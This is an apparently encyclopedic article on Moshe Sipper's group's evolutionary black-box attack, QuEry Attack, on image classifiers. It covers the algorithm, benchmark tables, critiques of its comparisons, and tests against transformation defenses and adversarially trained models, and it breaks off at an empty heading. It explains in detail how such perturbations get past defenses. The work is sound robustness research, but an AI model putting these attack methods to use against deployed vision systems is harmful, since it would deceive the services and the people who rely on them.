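# Moshe Sipper's adversarial attacks on image classifiers and captioning models

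## Adversarial examples and the origin of Sipper's attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the familiar case of photographs, a person sees the same cat in the original and the altered copy, but an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, labels the copy a dog. Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and co-workers described the effect in two papers from 2014 and 2015. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) cite both papers for it in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

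Moshe Sipper, a computer scientist at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Beer-Sheva, Israel, came to adversarial attacks from evolutionary computation, a branch of computing that borrows inheritance, random variation and selection from biology. He and two of his graduate students, Raz Lapid and Zvika Haramaty, used it to attack image classifiers. Their paper, *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022), introduced a method called QuEry Attack. A year later, in *I See Dead People*, Lapid and Sipper (2023) attacked a model that writes captions for pictures. This second attack uses gradients rather than evolution, although people often group the two together as evolutionary work.

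### Scores, labels and the size of a change

A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category. For example, an invented classifier with the categories cat, dog and fox might give a photograph of a cat logits of 4.1, 3.2 and 0.5. A standard formula called the softmax raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 70, 28 and 2 percent. The classifier chooses the most probable category, so the label is "cat". If someone adds a faint pattern to the photograph and the logits change to 3.5, 3.7 and 0.6, the probabilities become 44, 54 and 2 percent, and the label changes to "dog".

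The faint pattern is the perturbation. Its effect is easiest to follow through the margin, which is the logit of the correct category minus the highest logit among the others. The margin fell from 0.9 to −0.2, and any value below zero is an error. An attacker who accepts either wrong answer is running an untargeted attack. A targeted attack that requires "fox" would need a much larger change, because the fox logit would have to exceed both of the others.

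Changing a classifier's label is trivial without a limit on how much the image may change, because anyone could paste a dog over a cat. *Attackar* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022), the first draft of the QuEry Attack paper, therefore uses the customary two-part definition. If a classifier correctly labels an image x as y, then a second image x̂ is an adversarial example for x when the classifier gives x̂ a label other than y and the distance between x̂ and x is at most ε (epsilon).

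A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each from 0 to 255. Two distances between the original image and the altered one matter for Sipper's attacks. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single value. The ℓ2, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. QuEry Attack and the captioning attack both cap the ℓ∞ distance at ε. An ε of 6, often written 6/255, lets each value change by at most 6.

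The two distances can rank the same perturbations in opposite order. Inception-v3, a classifier common in this literature, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, each stored as 268,203 numbers. Shifting every number by 6 makes the largest change 6 and the Euclidean distance about 3,107. Turning a single black pixel white makes the largest change 255 but the Euclidean distance only about 442. Lapid and Sipper use both measures in the captioning attack. They cap the largest change to keep each alteration faint and penalize the Euclidean distance to limit the total change.

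Neither number measures what a person notices. In *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning*, Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues (2023) show QuEry Attack images at an ε of 6 from the standard collections ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) and CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories), and remark that the attack is less visible at higher resolution. The same ε can therefore be noticeable in one picture but not in another.

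### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its internal weights, and can therefore compute gradients. The gradient lists, for every number in the image, the rate at which the margin would change if that number moved a little. One backward pass through the network computes the entire list, and the attacker then nudges all the numbers in the harmful direction at once. A black-box attacker can only submit an image and read the answer, and each submission counts as one query. A gray-box attacker has partial access to the model. In the captioning attack, for example, Lapid and Sipper used the encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, but not the decoder, which turns those numbers into words.

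Black-box attackers differ in how much of the model's output they see. Lapid and colleagues call the black box "light" when the attacker receives scores and "dark" when the attacker receives only the final label. Other researchers call these attacks score-based and decision-based. If a perturbation lowers the cat's margin from 0.9 to 0.3, an attacker who sees scores knows that the change helped and can build on it, but one who sees only labels gets "cat" both times and learns almost nothing.

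QuEry Attack is score-based and works from logits. An attacker who receives all the probabilities instead, without heavy rounding, can compute the same margin, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. In the cat example, ln(0.70/0.28) is about 0.9, the original margin.

An attacker who lacks the model's weights cannot compute gradients by backpropagation, and has to submit each changed image to see how the model responds. Some attackers use their queries to train a substitute model, then attack the substitute with gradients and hope that the resulting images also fool the target. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, object that the two models never match exactly and that training a substitute for a model as large as Inception-v3 is hardly feasible.

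Other attackers estimate the gradient directly. They query the model after slightly raising one number in the image and again after slightly lowering it, then use the difference between the model's outputs to estimate one entry of the gradient. For Inception-v3, Alzantot and colleagues count 299 × 299 × 3 × 2 = 536,406 queries for one step of such an attack. ZOO (zeroth order optimization), the best-known attack of this kind, needs only two queries a step because it estimates one randomly chosen entry at a time, but it can then need a great many steps.

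Some defenses also make both true and estimated gradients useless, for instance by passing every image through JPEG compression, which has no usable derivative. Researchers call this gradient masking. Several groups turned to gradient-free attacks because they avoid both this problem and the effort of estimating gradients.

### Evolution and its rivals

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, which in an image attack are usually perturbed copies of one photograph. A fitness function scores each candidate. An attack could use the margin as the score, with lower values being better. Selection then picks parents, favouring the fitter candidates. Crossover combines pieces of two parents into a child, such as the top half of one perturbation and the bottom half of the other, and mutation makes a small random change to the child. The children form the next generation,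 and the cycle repeats until the classifier mislabels a candidate or the query budget runs out. Many versions also carry the best candidate over unchanged so that it isn't lost.

Measuring fitness takes one query per candidate, so 50 candidates over 100 generations use up to 5,000 queries. The algorithm tests random changes only after making them, so the number of queries it needs depends a good deal on the kind of change it tries.

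In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) made the search easy for an evolutionary algorithm by limiting how many pixels could change, to just one in the extreme case. That pixel could take any colour, so a one-pixel candidate is five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour. They used differential evolution without crossover, which makes a child by adding half the difference between two random candidates to a third, and keeps the child only if it beats its parent. Changing one pixel moved 16 percent of ImageNet test images into a wrong category, and 68 percent of images from a version of CIFAR-10 hosted by the data-science site Kaggle.

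The Kaggle figure should be interpreted cautiously because that collection includes blurred, rotated and noisy copies. On the original CIFAR-10 images, under tighter conditions, the success rate ranged from 22.6 to 35.2 percent across three networks. The search also required up to about 40,000 evaluations, with 400 candidates a round for up to 100 rounds, and Lapid and colleagues criticize it for this high query count.

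GenAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, spreads its changes over the whole image and keeps them within a limit ε. It starts from random noise, takes each value in a child from one of two parents, adds fresh noise to some values and trims any that exceed the limit. The attack is targeted, so fitness rises with the probability of the chosen wrong category and falls with the probabilities of the others. GenAttack needed about 2,126 times fewer queries than ZOO on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), 2,568 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 237 times fewer on ImageNet. ZOO uses so many queries that it was an easy baseline to beat, but the results did show that population-based search could need fewer queries than gradient estimation.

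The 2022 paper never compares QuEry Attack with GenAttack, the closest earlier evolutionary method. In the *Attackar* draft, Lapid and colleagues explain that they gave up on GenAttack after days of conflicting package versions, attempts to translate the code from one software library to another, and a question to the developers that went unanswered. The comparison would have been uneven anyway, because one attack is targeted and the other is not. The draft also criticises GenAttack's design because its fitness function ignores the distance from the original image and it selects parents in direct proportion to fitness, a scheme that has fallen out of favour.

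*Square Attack* (2019) keeps a single perturbed image instead of a population. At each step, it places a square patch of changed colour at a random position and retains the patch if the margin drops. The squares shrink as the search goes on, but the perturbation stays near the full permitted size throughout. The search starts from vertical stripes. Convolutional networks, classifiers that scan an image with small square filters, are especially vulnerable to this pattern.

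QuEry Attack takes the stripes, the shrinking squares and the margin from Square Attack, and adds a population with crossover. Its random changes thus come from a method that isn't evolutionary, and if it needs few queries, the squares may be part of the reason. Sipper's group has also kept using Square Attack itself. One of the group's later papers, *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), calls it "a strong baseline for black-box adversarial evaluation".

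### Sipper's case for evolution, and who paid for the attacks

Sipper had argued for evolutionary methods long before he attacked a classifier. According to *Résumé* (Sipper, 2024), he spent six years as a senior researcher at the Swiss technical university EPFL, moved to Ben-Gurion University in 2001, and won six prizes between 2005 and 2013 in the Humies, a competition for evolved results that rival human work. His winning entries included programs that play FreeCell and solve chess problems. In 2010 he and Michael Orlov predicted that within about fifty years people would routinely use evolution to program computers. Sipper still displays this forecast in *Darwinian Software Engineering*.

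The fullest statement of the case for evolutionary computation is an editorial by Sipper, Olson and Moore (2017). In *Evolutionary computation*, they called the field "The Next Big Thing" and listed its advantages over deep learning, beginning with a lesser need for a gradient. The editorial is advocacy and contains no experiment, but that first advantage fits the black-box attacker's situation rather well. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, claims more narrowly that evolution suits attacks where the search space is discrete, constrained or non-differentiable, or where queries are the only access. Its examples range from image perturbations to prompts for generative models and AI agents. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper also based their case on the attacker's lack of gradients when they entered QuEry Attack in the Humies.

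Much of the funding came from Trust.AI, a consortium of companies and universities that the Israeli Innovation Authority funds to study adversarial AI. In *Research*, Sipper lists a $376,000 Trust.AI grant for 2022 to 2025, for attacks and defenses on computer-vision and tabular models, and a separate $24,000 for evolutionary attacks. By February 2024 the consortium's members included Ben-Gurion University and DeepKeep, according to BUFFERZONE (2024), a security firm that joined that month. DeepKeep is a Tel Aviv company, founded in 2021, that sells security for AI systems (SecurityWeek, *DeepKeep Launches AI-Native Security Platform With $10 Million in Seed Funding*). The 2022 draft lists only the university as Lapid's affiliation, but the June 2023 captioning paper also lists DeepKeep. Lapid, one of that paper's two authors, thus had disclosed ties to a business that gains when customers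 worry about such attacks.

Lapid and colleagues called their evolutionary attack "Attackar", for "Attack of the Evolutionary Adversary", in a draft of August 2022. In September they renamed it QuEry Attack, short for Query-Efficient Evolutionary Attack. They submitted the paper on September 13 to the journal *Algorithms*, which published it on October 31. A reviewer had objected that the classifiers in the tests dated from 2014 to 2016. Lapid and colleagues replied that they had designed the attack for convolutional networks and had added this to the title.

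The group also attacked object detectors and explanation maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a classification. *Melting Pot*, a survey from June 2023, covers both, along with QuEry Attack, among eight of the group's own projects. It concludes that evolution and machine learning form "a powerful alliance". Because the group chose the eight as successes, the survey is better evidence of their research programme than of how often combining the two works. It does not include the captioning attack, which dates from the same month. Sipper and Lapid, who had by then moved to the software company Intuit, returned to evolutionary search in November 2026, when they and two co-authors used it to make images for an experiment with human observers.

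## Benchmark tests of QuEry Attack on undefended classifiers

Lapid and colleagues ran most of their tests on undefended classifiers, and QuEry Attack beat its two rivals in most of them. However, the rivals' figures have problems, and much of QuEry Attack's success came from a striped pattern, borrowed from Square Attack, that it applied before evolution began.

### How the algorithm works

QuEry Attack breeds perturbed copies of one photograph until the classifier mislabels one of them. For a copy x̂ of an image x whose correct label is y, the fitness is

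fitness(x̂) = f_y(x̂) − max_{c≠y} f_c(x̂) + λ‖x̂ − x‖₂

The first two terms are the margin. The third is a weight λ, which Lapid and colleagues set to 1, times the Euclidean distance from the original, with pixel values rescaled from 0 to 1. Lower fitness is better. A candidate with a margin of 0.3 at a distance of 9.1 scores 9.4, which is worse than the 9.2 for a candidate with a margin of 0.1 at the same distance.

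The population has 70 candidates. Each begins as the photograph overlaid with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and in each stripe the red, green and blue values each go up or down by ε at random. The attack ends if the classifier mislabels any of these candidates.

Otherwise the algorithm creates a new generation. It chooses each parent by tournament selection, drawing 25 candidates at random and taking the fittest. If the 25 are all different, the best candidate in the population appears in about 36 percent of the draws and is chosen each time, so a few strong candidates produce most of the children. Two-point crossover then arranges each parent's pixels in a line, picks two random cut points and swaps the pixels between them. When the line runs row by row, a child gets a horizontal band of one parent's pattern and the rest from the other.

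Mutation places a square at a random position on each of the two children. Inside the square, each colour channel shifts by 2ε up or down, and the algorithm trims any change beyond ε. Each pair of parents contributes both mutated children and an unmutated copy of one of them to the next generation. Twenty-three pairs supply 69 candidates, and the fittest member of the old generation survives unchanged as the seventieth.

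The squares shrink as queries accumulate. Each square's side is √(p × height × width), where p is the share of the image it covers. Initially p is 0.1, which gives a square about 71 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image. The algorithm halves p after 40, 200, 800 and 4,000 queries and four more times by query 32,000, when the square is about 4 pixels wide. The 71-pixel square may never appear, because scoring the first population takes 70 queries, and by then p would already have halved on the published schedule. The first square would therefore be about 50 pixels wide.

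Lapid and colleagues added the distance term because most of their evolved images lay at the edge of the permitted range, and they wanted to favour images closer to the original. With the published operators, the term has little effect. If the stripes cover the whole photograph, as they do in Square Attack, every colour value starts shifted by +ε or −ε. Crossover only exchanges these shifts, and mutation only flips their signs. At an ε of 6 on a 224 by 224 image, the distance is then about 9.1 for every candidate, apart from small differences where a pixel is already almost black or white. When a reviewer asked for further metrics, Lapid and colleagues replied that "the MSE is always the given epsilon". Strictly, the mean squared error would be ε squared, but if the error is constant, so is the penalty, and it can't favour one candidate over another.

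### Set-up and results

Lapid and colleagues tested QuEry Attack on Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, three convolutional networks that correctly label 73.3 to 78.8 percent of ImageNet test images and about 94 percent of CIFAR-10 images. For MNIST, they trained their own small convolutional network, which reached 98.9 percent accuracy. Each test used 200 randomly chosen images that the network classified correctly. The attack could make up to 42,000 queries per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (600 generations of 70 queries each) and 84,000 on ImageNet. Lapid and colleagues chose the algorithm's settings by limited trial and error and kept them the same throughout.

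The researchers compared QuEry Attack with AdversarialPSO and Square Attack, running the latter from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox software library. AdversarialPSO uses particle swarm optimization, in which a population of candidate perturbations moves toward the best ones found so far. The table gives ten of the 26 published rows, with the attack success rate followed by the median number of queries.

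| Test | ε | QuEry Attack | Square Attack | AdversarialPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 12 | 100%, 22 | 95.5%, 32 | 97%, 102 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 6 | 99.5%, 276 | 99.0%, 263 | 95%, 285 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6 | 100%, 211 | 99.0%, 248 | 95%, 285 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16-BN | 6 | 100%, 77 | 100%, 86 | 95%, 285 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 24 | 100%, 1 | 89.5%, 5 | 97.5%, 31 |
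| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 6 | 91.0%, 428 | 95.5%, 776 | 94.5%, 223 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 6 | 99.0%, 565 | 87.0%, 449 | 94.5%, 223 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16-BN | 6 | 95.5%, 741 | 88.5%, 890 | 94.5%, 223 |
| MNIST, small network | 80 | 100%, 5 | 86.0%, 14 | 76%, 2,675 |
| MNIST, small network | 60 | 93.5%, 72 | 93.0%, 77 | 99%, 292 |

QuEry Attack matched or beat Square Attack's success rate in 25 of the 26 rows and had a lower median query count in 24. Its success rate was lower only on CIFAR-10 with Inception-v3 at an ε of 6, where it fooled the network on 182 images and Square Attack did so on 191. The two rows where its median query count was higher were also at an ε of 6. AdversarialPSO had a higher success rate than QuEry Attack on MNIST at an ε of 60 and needed fewer queries in several CIFAR-10 rows. Lapid and colleagues concluded that the results "demonstrate the superior performance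 of QuEry Attack" in both success and query efficiency.

### How much of this was evolution

Scoring the starting population takes 70 queries, so a median of 70 or less means that at least half the successful attacks needed only stripes. The median is that low in 18 of the 26 rows, including every ImageNet row with an ε of 12 or more. Those ImageNet rows all have a success rate of 100 percent, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of all the images. At an ε of 24, the ImageNet medians are all 1, so the first random set of stripes was usually enough.

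Lapid and colleagues acknowledge part of this, calling the stripes "highly potent" and writing that the attack sometimes succeeds during initialization. "Sometimes" is too weak, because in more than two-thirds of the table the attack succeeds on the typical image at that stage.

QuEry Attack typically needs more generations at an ε of 6. The median of 276 queries on Inception-v3 falls in the third generation of children, and the highest median, 741 on CIFAR-10, falls in the tenth. On ImageNet, QuEry Attack and Square Attack are also closest at this ε. The paper has no run without stripes and none without crossover, so its results don't show how much breeding added to what the squares would have achieved alone.

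*Square Attack* reports a test of two components that QuEry Attack also uses, the initial stripes and the square-shaped changes, on ResNet-50 with an ε of 12.75. Replacing the stripes with a uniformly random start raised the median from 11 to 26 queries. Keeping the stripes but scattering the changed pixels, instead of grouping them in squares, raised the average from 73 to 339 queries. The stripes thus account for many of the quick successes, and the squares for much of the reduction in queries on harder images.

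The classifier can score a whole generation of QuEry Attack's population in parallel, a practical advantage that Lapid and colleagues stress. But an attacker who does this gives up the lowest query counts. A median of 1 is possible only if the count stops at the first successful candidate, and submitting the starting population as a batch always uses 70 queries.

### Problems with the comparison

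AdversarialPSO's figures are the same for all three networks because technical difficulties led Lapid and colleagues to run it only on the models its developers had planned for, and they copied the results into every row. On ImageNet that model was Inception-v3, so the four Inception-v3 rows compare the two attacks on the same type of network, and QuEry Attack won all four. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, AdversarialPSO attacked networks that its developers had trained themselves, so QuEry Attack's wins and losses against it there are not evidence of which attack is better.

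Square Attack's figures look wrong in places. Any perturbation allowed at an ε of 6 is also allowed at 24, so a well-run attack should rarely do worse with the larger limit. On CIFAR-10 with Inception-v3, Square Attack's success rate fell from 95.5 to 94.5, 92.5 and 89.5 percent as ε rose from 6 to 24. It rose from 87 to 92 percent on ResNet-50 and stayed roughly level on VGG-16-BN. On MNIST, both Square Attack and AdversarialPSO did worse at an ε of 80 than at 60, and AdversarialPSO's median number of queries rose from 292 to 2,675.

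A later test adds to the doubt. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) ran Square Attack on 9,498 CIFAR-10 images, with an ε of 8 and at most 10,000 queries each, and it succeeded on all of them. They attacked ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, so the comparison isn't exact. But Lapid and colleagues gave Square Attack four times as many queries and, in most rows, a larger ε, and it still failed on up to 13 percent of CIFAR-10 images.

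All 26 of Square Attack's median query counts also equal 5 plus a multiple of 3 (5, 8, 14, 17 and so on up to 890), although the original algorithm makes one query per step. The pattern would fit a version that calls the model three times per step. Because Lapid and colleagues count every prediction as a query, the extra calls would inflate Square Attack's totals. At one query per step, its ImageNet medians at an ε of 6 would be about 87, 82 and 28, against QuEry Attack's 276, 211 and 77, so QuEry Attack would clearly lose all three rows. This is an inference from the printed numbers, and checking the toolbox's code could rule it out.

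The original Square Attack results allow a comparison that doesn't rely on the toolbox. On 1,000 ImageNet images at an ε of 12.75, *Square Attack* gives medians of 24 queries on Inception-v3, 11 on ResNet-50 and 1 on VGG-16-BN. QuEry Attack's medians at an ε of 12 are 22, 13 and 1. The image samples and ε limits differ slightly, but the two attacks seem to perform about equally. Medians this low mostly measure the effect of the stripes that both attacks use.

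Medians also don't show how many queries the difficult images took. Square Attack averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3, eight times its median, because a minority of images took far more queries than the rest. Lapid and colleagues published no averages, so we don't know how many queries QuEry Attack needed on the hardest images, where its population of candidate images might help most.

### Transfer to other networks

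An attacker who can't query the target network might evolve an image against another network and then use it on the target. Lapid and colleagues tried this with 200 ImageNet images that both networks classified correctly.

| From → to | ε = 24 | ε = 18 | ε = 12 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 47.5% | 33.5% | 13.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16-BN | 90.0% | 81.5% | 61.5% | 28.5% |
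| VGG-16-BN → Inception-v3 | 59.0% | 46.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |

They suggest that adversarial images transfer most easily from ResNet-50 to VGG-16-BN because the ResNet design followed VGG's use of small 3 by 3 filters. VGG-16-BN is also the easiest of the three to fool, with the lowest median at an ε of 6.

The paper gives no baseline for judging the high transfer rates. At an ε of 24, a single random set of stripes fooled each network on at least half the images, since the median query count was 1 for all three. The 59 percent transfer rate from VGG-16-BN to Inception-v3 may therefore be little better than what fresh random stripes would achieve. At an ε of 6, where random stripes rarely suffice, the transferred images failed between 71 and 88 percent of the time.

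### The reviewers and the Humies entry

Lapid and colleagues called the three networks "state-of-the-art" in the preprint they posted before review. The *Algorithms* reviewer objected in the first round that the networks were dated, and the group changed the description to "commonly used". The reviewer then asked whether the method still worked on current models and answered, "Maybe not." Lapid and colleagues replied that the three were still the best convolutional networks and that recent attack papers also used them. They left newer designs called vision transformers to future work, saying these needed more data and computing power than they had. The reviewer repeated the objection in the third round, and the journal published the paper without a test on a newer model.

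The same reviewer doubted that the attack could efficiently fool a real online service such as Google Images, TinEye or Yandex. Lapid and colleagues called this a good question, said they were "currently pursuing" it, and hoped to report findings soon. The published paper has no such test. This matters because the attack needs a score for each category, and some services return only a label or a list of matching pictures. A service may also limit or charge for queries, which would make a budget of 84,000 per image unrealistic.

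Lapid and colleagues made stronger claims when they entered the attack in the Humies. They wrote that past achievements were either gradient-based or "of far lesser quality". Square Attack doesn't use gradients, and it came within one or two images of QuEry Attack's success rate in every ImageNet row at an ε of 6. The entry also calls the evolved images "entirely indistinguishable to the human eye", while the paper calls them "barely distinguishable". Neither document includes a test with human observers.

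### Populations against random search

Square Attack can also be considered evolutionary, because it uses the kind of search that researchers in evolutionary computation call a (1+1) evolution strategy. In this strategy, one parent produces one mutated child, and the better of the two survives.

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a population helps. In its method, candidates move toward an average of the whole group, weighted in favor of the better ones, while random noise keeps them exploring. When the population adjusted the positions and sizes of 50 squares, the attack failed on 20.9 percent of ImageNet images with Inception-v3. The failure rate fell to 1.2 percent with a population of ten and random squares as the noise, shrunk according to Square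 Attack's rule.

Even this version didn't beat Square Attack overall. At an ε of 12.75, its successful attacks averaged 227 queries on Inception-v3, 96 on ResNet-50 and 40 on VGG-16-BN, compared with 197, 73 and 31 for Square Attack. It did better only on the median for ResNet-50, with 10 queries against 11. Roith and colleagues took Square Attack's figures from the original paper instead of rerunning it, so small differences mean little.

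The result doesn't carry over directly to QuEry Attack. Roith and colleagues point out that averaging candidates blurs their squares and weakens the perturbation. QuEry Attack's crossover instead copies parts of candidates at full strength. In 50 attacks on Inception-v3, Roith and colleagues also found that candidates that drifted toward the group's average needed fewer queries than candidates that wandered independently. But independent wandering is a weaker baseline than Square Attack, which discards changes that don't help.

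In theory, a population of candidates could help an attack avoid getting stuck in local optima. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran a simple local search on the same images from different random seeds. It ended at different perturbations of varying quality, which indicates many local optima. They then compared seven population methods that change pixels freely, without squares or stripes, using 500 candidates for up to 500 rounds. On CIFAR-10, nearly all attacks failed at an ε of 2.55, and most methods succeeded on the majority of images only at 25.5 or more. They didn't include Square Attack, and they describe the effect of the choice of optimizer on score-based attacks as "under-explored". Square Attack's failure rate of 0.3 percent or less on the three undefended ImageNet networks suggests that getting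 stuck is seldom a serious problem there.

More elaborate search can still reduce the number of queries on hard images. Krone and colleagues train a small neural network during each attack to predict which perturbations will work, so they can try many candidates without querying the target. On the hardest 5 percent of ImageNet images for Inception-v3, their attack averaged 2,069 queries, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack. Their method isn't evolutionary, but it shows that random squares can be improved on in the hard cases that QuEry Attack's medians don't reflect.

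Their experiments also bear on the reviewer's question about newer models. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and compares them with one another, instead of scanning the image with small filters. With an ε of 12.75 and 1,000 ImageNet images per model, Square Attack's median rose from 31 queries on Inception-v3 to 102 on the transformer ViT-B/16. Krone and colleagues attribute the rise to the stripes the attack starts from, which its inventors chose for convolutional networks, although they didn't test the stripes separately. The average fell slightly, from 221 queries on Inception-v3 to 204 on the transformer, with success above 99 percent on both. This fits their explanation, since Square Attack lost many of its instant successes but was no slower overall. QuEry Attack starts from the same stripes, so it would probably lose many of its instant successes too, though its square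 mutations might still work.

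## Tests on defended classifiers and with human observers

Lapid and colleagues also ran QuEry Attack against defended classifiers. Simple image transformations hardly slowed the attack and often made it easier, while adversarial training slowed it considerably. The group took the ease of fooling networks as a sign that networks process images quite differently from people. Four years later, Sipper and Lapid helped test this idea on human observers.

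### Defenses that hide gradients

JPEG compression masks gradients because it rounds numbers. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the computed gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. But larger changes still survive the rounding, and the classifier itself is as fragile as before.

QuEry Attack instead uses the classifier's scores, which already include the effect of the compression, so the search adapts to the defense even if the attacker doesn't know about it.

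RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists a case where gradient-free search helped expose a weak defense. The defense, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest signals in each network layer and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps instead of changing smoothly. Under the leaderboard's standard attacks, the classifier got 18.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images right. A gradient attack combined with 30 restarts of Square Attack cut that to 7.4 percent.

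Lapid and colleagues note that white-box attackers can also get around gradient masking by altering the part of the model that hides the gradient, for instance by replacing a rounding step with a smooth approximation. Beating such a defense is therefore fairly weak evidence of an attack's strength.

Lapid and colleagues tested three defences that transform an image before Inception-v3 classifies it: JPEG compression at quality 70 out of 100, reducing each colour channel from 256 levels to eight (a bit depth of 3), and smoothing by averaging over windows of 5 by 5 pixels. They attacked only images that the network still classified correctly after the transformation. The table gives the attack's success rate and median number of queries, with the undefended results for comparison.

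| Defense | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | CIFAR-10, ε = 6 | ImageNet, ε = 12 | ImageNet, ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5%, 20 | 91.0%, 428 | 100%, 22 | 99.5%, 276 |
| JPEG compression | 98.0%, 13 | 93.5%, 287 | 97.5%, 14 | 99.5%, 311 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 99.5%, 5 | 96.0%, 72 | 100%, 27 | 99.5%, 145 |
| Spatial smoothing | 100%, 1 | 99.0%, 6 | 100%, 2 | 99.5%, 144 |

At an ε of 6, only JPEG compression on ImageNet raised the median number of queries, from 276 to 311. Smoothing on CIFAR-10 cut it from 428 to 6, which made the attack much easier. The higher success rates on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to a larger query budget, 84,000 per image instead of 42,000, but that can't explain the lower median.

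Smoothing should weaken the attack's stripes by averaging them. If five neighbouring stripes each shift a colour up or down by 6 at random, their average shifts it by only about 2. Yet the attack needed a median of only 6 queries, which means the weakened stripes usually fooled the network without any evolution. This is probably because a 5 by 5 blur removes much of the detail in a 32 by 32 picture, leaving the network close to an error even when its label is still right. Lapid and colleagues write that they chose settings that would not be destructive, but they don't report how many images the network got wrong after smoothing alone.

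Reducing the bit depth has a different weakness because it turns many small changes into fewer large ones. Eight levels lie about 36 steps apart, so rounding usually erases a change of 6. About one time in six, though, the value rounds to the next level instead, and the change becomes 36.

Lapid and colleagues ran only QuEry Attack on these defended networks. It got past the transformations, but the results don't show whether Square Attack or a gradient-based attack would have done worse.

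### Adversarially trained classifiers

In adversarial training, developers search for a perturbation of each training image, within a chosen ε, that raises the model's error. They then adjust the weights so that the model labels the perturbed image correctly. After many rounds, perturbations within ε change the model's answers less often.

Lapid and colleagues took two such models from RobustBench, both wider variants of ResNet: WideResNet-50-2 for ImageNet and WideResNet-70-16 for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at an ε of 6, QuEry Attack succeeded on 93.5 percent of images with a median of 1,187 queries, compared with medians of 77 to 276 on the three undefended networks. On CIFAR-10 at an ε of 12, it succeeded on 85 percent with a median of 487 queries. Without the defense, it had succeeded on at least 97.5 percent with a median of at most 96. Allowing larger changes raised the success rate to 98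 percent on ImageNet at an ε of 12 and 94.5 percent on CIFAR-10 at 18. Lapid and colleagues concluded that the attack "succeeds at breaking those strongly defended models".

Whether this counts as breaking them depends on the ε the models were built to withstand. RobustBench ranks ImageNet models at an ε of 4 and CIFAR-10 models at 8. The ImageNet model appears to come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, by Salman, Ilyas and colleagues. Reznik and colleagues used that model in their own study and describe all their classifiers as developed for an ε of 4. The CIFAR-10 model matches a 2021 RobustBench entry. RobustBench marks entries that used an ε other than 8, and this one is unmarked.

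All four tests therefore exceeded the limit by at least half. They show that the protection fades beyond the range used in training, but not that the training failed within that range. The fading matters in practice because a real attacker has no reason to stop at an ε of 4.

Other tests do cover that range. AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard set of four attacks, includes Square Attack as well as white-box methods. Reznik and colleagues report that, on a sample of 1,000 images, it lowers the ImageNet model's accuracy from 70.5 to 40.0 percent at an ε of 4. At an ε of 8, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy falls from 88.7 to 66.1 percent. AutoAttack thus makes the two models misclassify about 43 and 26 percent, respectively, of the images they had classified correctly. QuEry Attack has much less information, so it would be unlikely to do better at the same limits.

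A smaller problem is that Lapid and colleagues reused the 200 images from their earlier tests. The undefended networks had classified these images correctly, but they do not mention checking whether the adversarially trained models did too. Without that check, an image that a model already misclassified would count as a successful attack, typically after one query.

The effect on the success rate is probably small. Inception-v3 labels 78.8 percent of all test images correctly and the defended model about 70.5 percent, so the defended model must miss at least a tenth of the images Inception-v3 gets right. If Inception-v3 had labelled all 200 ImageNet pictures correctly, the defended model would miss at least about 21 of them. Removing 21 automatic successes would lower the success rate only from 93.5 to about 93 percent. The effect on the median would be larger, because every automatic success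 pulls it down.

Defended classifiers have improved since, though slowly. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 model from the QuEry Attack test ranked twelfth on RobustBench. The top model, an even larger network whose developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data, classified 93.7 percent of unaltered images correctly and 73.7 percent under attack. An adversarially trained model from 2018 scores 44.0 percent under attack, and an undefended model scores zero. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, none published after 2024. On ImageNet, the best of the 21 robust models that Reznik and colleagues examined scored 62.3 percent under attack at an ε of 4.

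### Detecting attacks instead of resisting them

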